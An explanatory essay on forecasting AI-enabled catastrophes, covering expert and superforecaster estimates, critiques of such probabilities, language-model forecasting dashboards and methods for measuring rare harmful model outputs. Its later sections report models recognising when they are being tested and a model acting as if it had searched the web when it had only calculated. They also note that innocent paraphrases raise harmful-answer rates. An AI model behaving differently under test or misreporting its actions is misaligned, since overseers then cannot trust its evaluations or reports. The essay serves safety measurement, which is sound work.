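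Superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI progress in that tournament. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Forecasting an AI-enabled epidemic requires good judgement about both laboratories and AI, and neither group did better on both.

### Fifty years without an epidemic

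The simplest way to check the epidemic forecast would be to wait. Suppose the true risk stays the same every year and no such epidemic happens for fifty years. The chance of this is

- at 0.3% a year: 0.997⁵⁰ = 86%
- at 1.5% a year: 0.985⁵⁰ = 47%

Fifty quiet years would therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.8 to one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would then be 65% confident in the lower one. It would take about 250 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to one. Even the 0.005% and 1% from the later survey are hard to tell apart, because fifty quiet years would favour the lower figure by only 1.6 to one.

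An epidemic next year would be more informative, because it would favour 1.5% over 0.3% by five to one. But people might not agree on whether it counted, since they still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The calculation also assumes the risk stays constant for decades, but AI and the safeguards around it change every few months.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. Their essay is about human extinction, but much of it applies to other unprecedented disasters. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a government must justify limits on people's freedom, and they argue that a probability has no authority without the reasoning behind it.

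A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. A forecaster could also rely on a well-tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, but there is no such theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even after months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it near zero.

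Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record is a poor guide to whether to trust their estimates of rare risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%, and so hugely exaggerate the rarest risks. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably showing that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

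These figures are so large because rare events are a tiny part of the mix. A test made up only of rare events would be much faster. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million, probably none will happen. If the 1% estimates were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Such a test could therefore detect this exaggeration in principle, but it is hard to find 300 events that are rare, independent and similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to apply to it.

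Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring also pushes estimates up. A forecaster who considers one in a million and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one.

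They do not object to companies using such forecasts privately. They also favour forecasts of nearer events with clear outcomes, such as economic effects, and the laboratory trial is a good example of such an event.

### The forecasters' replies

Forecasters reply that any decision implies some odds, and that critics can hold people to a stated probability but not to a phrase such as "serious risk". Such accountability is a good reason to publish estimates, but it does not make them accurate.

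A reader commenting on the essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, which is a claim about the odds. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why governments should not also want policies that do good if the risk is high.

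According to another comment, a single probability of disaster doesn't show a government how much a policy would change the risk, because it already includes a guess about what governments will do. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody deflects it, but AI has no equally clear "nobody acts" case, since companies make their products more controllable for commercial reasons. In its questions about safeguards, the Institute partly addresses this problem by asking for the risk with and without particular measures.

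A rough estimate can be enough for some of these decisions. In the survey, experts estimated that the safeguards would cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. At $10 million a death, the reduction is worth $8.5 billion a year, or $85 million if the experts' figures are 100 times too high. A government could therefore justify a screening law that costs $50 million a year on either figure, provided it delivered most of the benefit. A ban on publishing model weights that cost the economy $2 billion a year could be justified only on the experts' figures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against expensive policies like this one.

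### Matching the definitions

Headlines make estimates of AI catastrophe look even further apart than they are, because they mix different events and dates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists personal estimates ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, whereas the Institute describes his 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

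The forecasts below are easier to compare because they all concern a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least a tenth of humanity, with small differences in wording. The 2022 figures come from a summary of the tournament by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The figures for a 2026 panel of AI experts come from the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives the forecasts by language models.

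| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The overall forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of about six, far less than the personal estimates do. Each figure is a median, so the individuals in each group disagree much more than this. The experts' 2022 and 2026 forecasts for 2030 barely differ, but the 2022 forecast covers about eight years and the 2026 forecast about four and a half, so the yearly risk is roughly 50% higher in the 2026 forecast.

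Changing the definition of catastrophe affects the estimate more than changing the forecasters does. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, about 30 times its estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity. In July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that 272 surveyed experts gave a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm "that could kill millions". But according to MIT FutureTech, the survey's "catastrophic" level also includes $100 billion of financial losses and a global loss of privacy, neither of which has to kill anyone.

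### Language models as forecasters

The last row of the table comes from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the Institute launched in September 2026. Four language models make the forecasts: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the dashboard shows the median. The process runs weekly (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). A human panel would find it exhausting to answer so many questions so often.

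The models' forecasts also depend on AI progress. When each model assumed that the best score on an index of AI capabilities six months later would reach the upper quartile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42.

The Institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's forecasting test. This is good evidence about questions whose answers become known. *Scalable Delphi* distinguishes forecasts that can eventually be scored from estimates of quantities that nobody will ever observe. The risk of a catastrophe in a given year is such a quantity, so neither a model's success on ForecastBench nor a superforecaster's success on the laboratory trial shows an ability to estimate it.

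Agreement between the models is also weak evidence, because all four come from OpenAI and Anthropic and can read earlier forecasts online. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that human forecasters would anchor on published medians, and a model that searches for "probability of AI catastrophe" could do the same. Even so, the four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

The dashboard is more useful for examining the assumptions behind the forecasts. It shows a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe within twelve months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. Together these imply a risk of about 0.14% a year after the first year, which is 14 times the first-year risk. A reader can then look for the reason the models' forecasts rise so sharply and decide whether it is convincing.

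### Which links researchers can measure

Assessors don't need expert opinion for every step of a pathway, because some steps can be measured. For example, researchers can run a model many times to measure how often it misbehaves. But a developer may test a few thousand requests before release and then receive billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen every day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extrapolate. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request has some probability p of producing a harmful answer, even if the model almost always refuses. The researchers measure p for each test request and look at how the highest value grows with the number of requests, n. In their data, −log p falls as a power of n, which makes it a straight line on the right kind of graph. They fit the line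 to the ten highest values and extend it. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by three-quarters, so 10⁻⁸ becomes 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻⁴·⁵. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse tests. However, both sets of requests came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model.

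A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked one small model for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For an innocent-looking paraphrase, the chance was 19%. To measure such small probabilities with few samples, they altered the model to make it misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a case. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

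Other researchers are trying to extend these methods. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use only the original model and spend more of their samples on partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses models that act as agents. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces scoring rules for very small probabilities, the kind of tool Narayanan and Kapoor thought was missing. These rules help here because researchers can check an estimate by running a small model millions of times, whereas they cannot rerun a year of history to check a forecast.

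OpenAI has compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. The predictions were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and concerned the model using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Overall, the predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, though they were more accurate for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

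This method also reduces the problem of models that recognise tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method would probably miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it.

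For a biological attack, the evidence differs from link to link:

| Link | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives dangerous help | Repeated sampling and simulated conversations | Attackers choose their wording |
| The help makes a beginner more capable | Randomised trials | Few successes, and models soon out of date |
| Somebody tries | Past attacks and intelligence | Very few cases, much of the evidence secret |
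| The attack becomes an epidemic | Past outbreaks and disease models | A new pathogen may behave differently |

Data on small harms do not fill the gaps in evidence about unprecedented risks. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would describe today's technology rather than the systems people are worried about.

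Better measurement of the first two links would reduce the overall uncertainty only modestly. Suppose an assessor knows each of them to within a factor of three, but the number of people who would try only to within a factor of 30. If the errors are independent, the product of the three is uncertain by a factor of about 42. Measuring the first two links perfectly would reduce that factor only to 30. Narrowing the number of attackers to within a factor of ten would instead reduce it to about 16.
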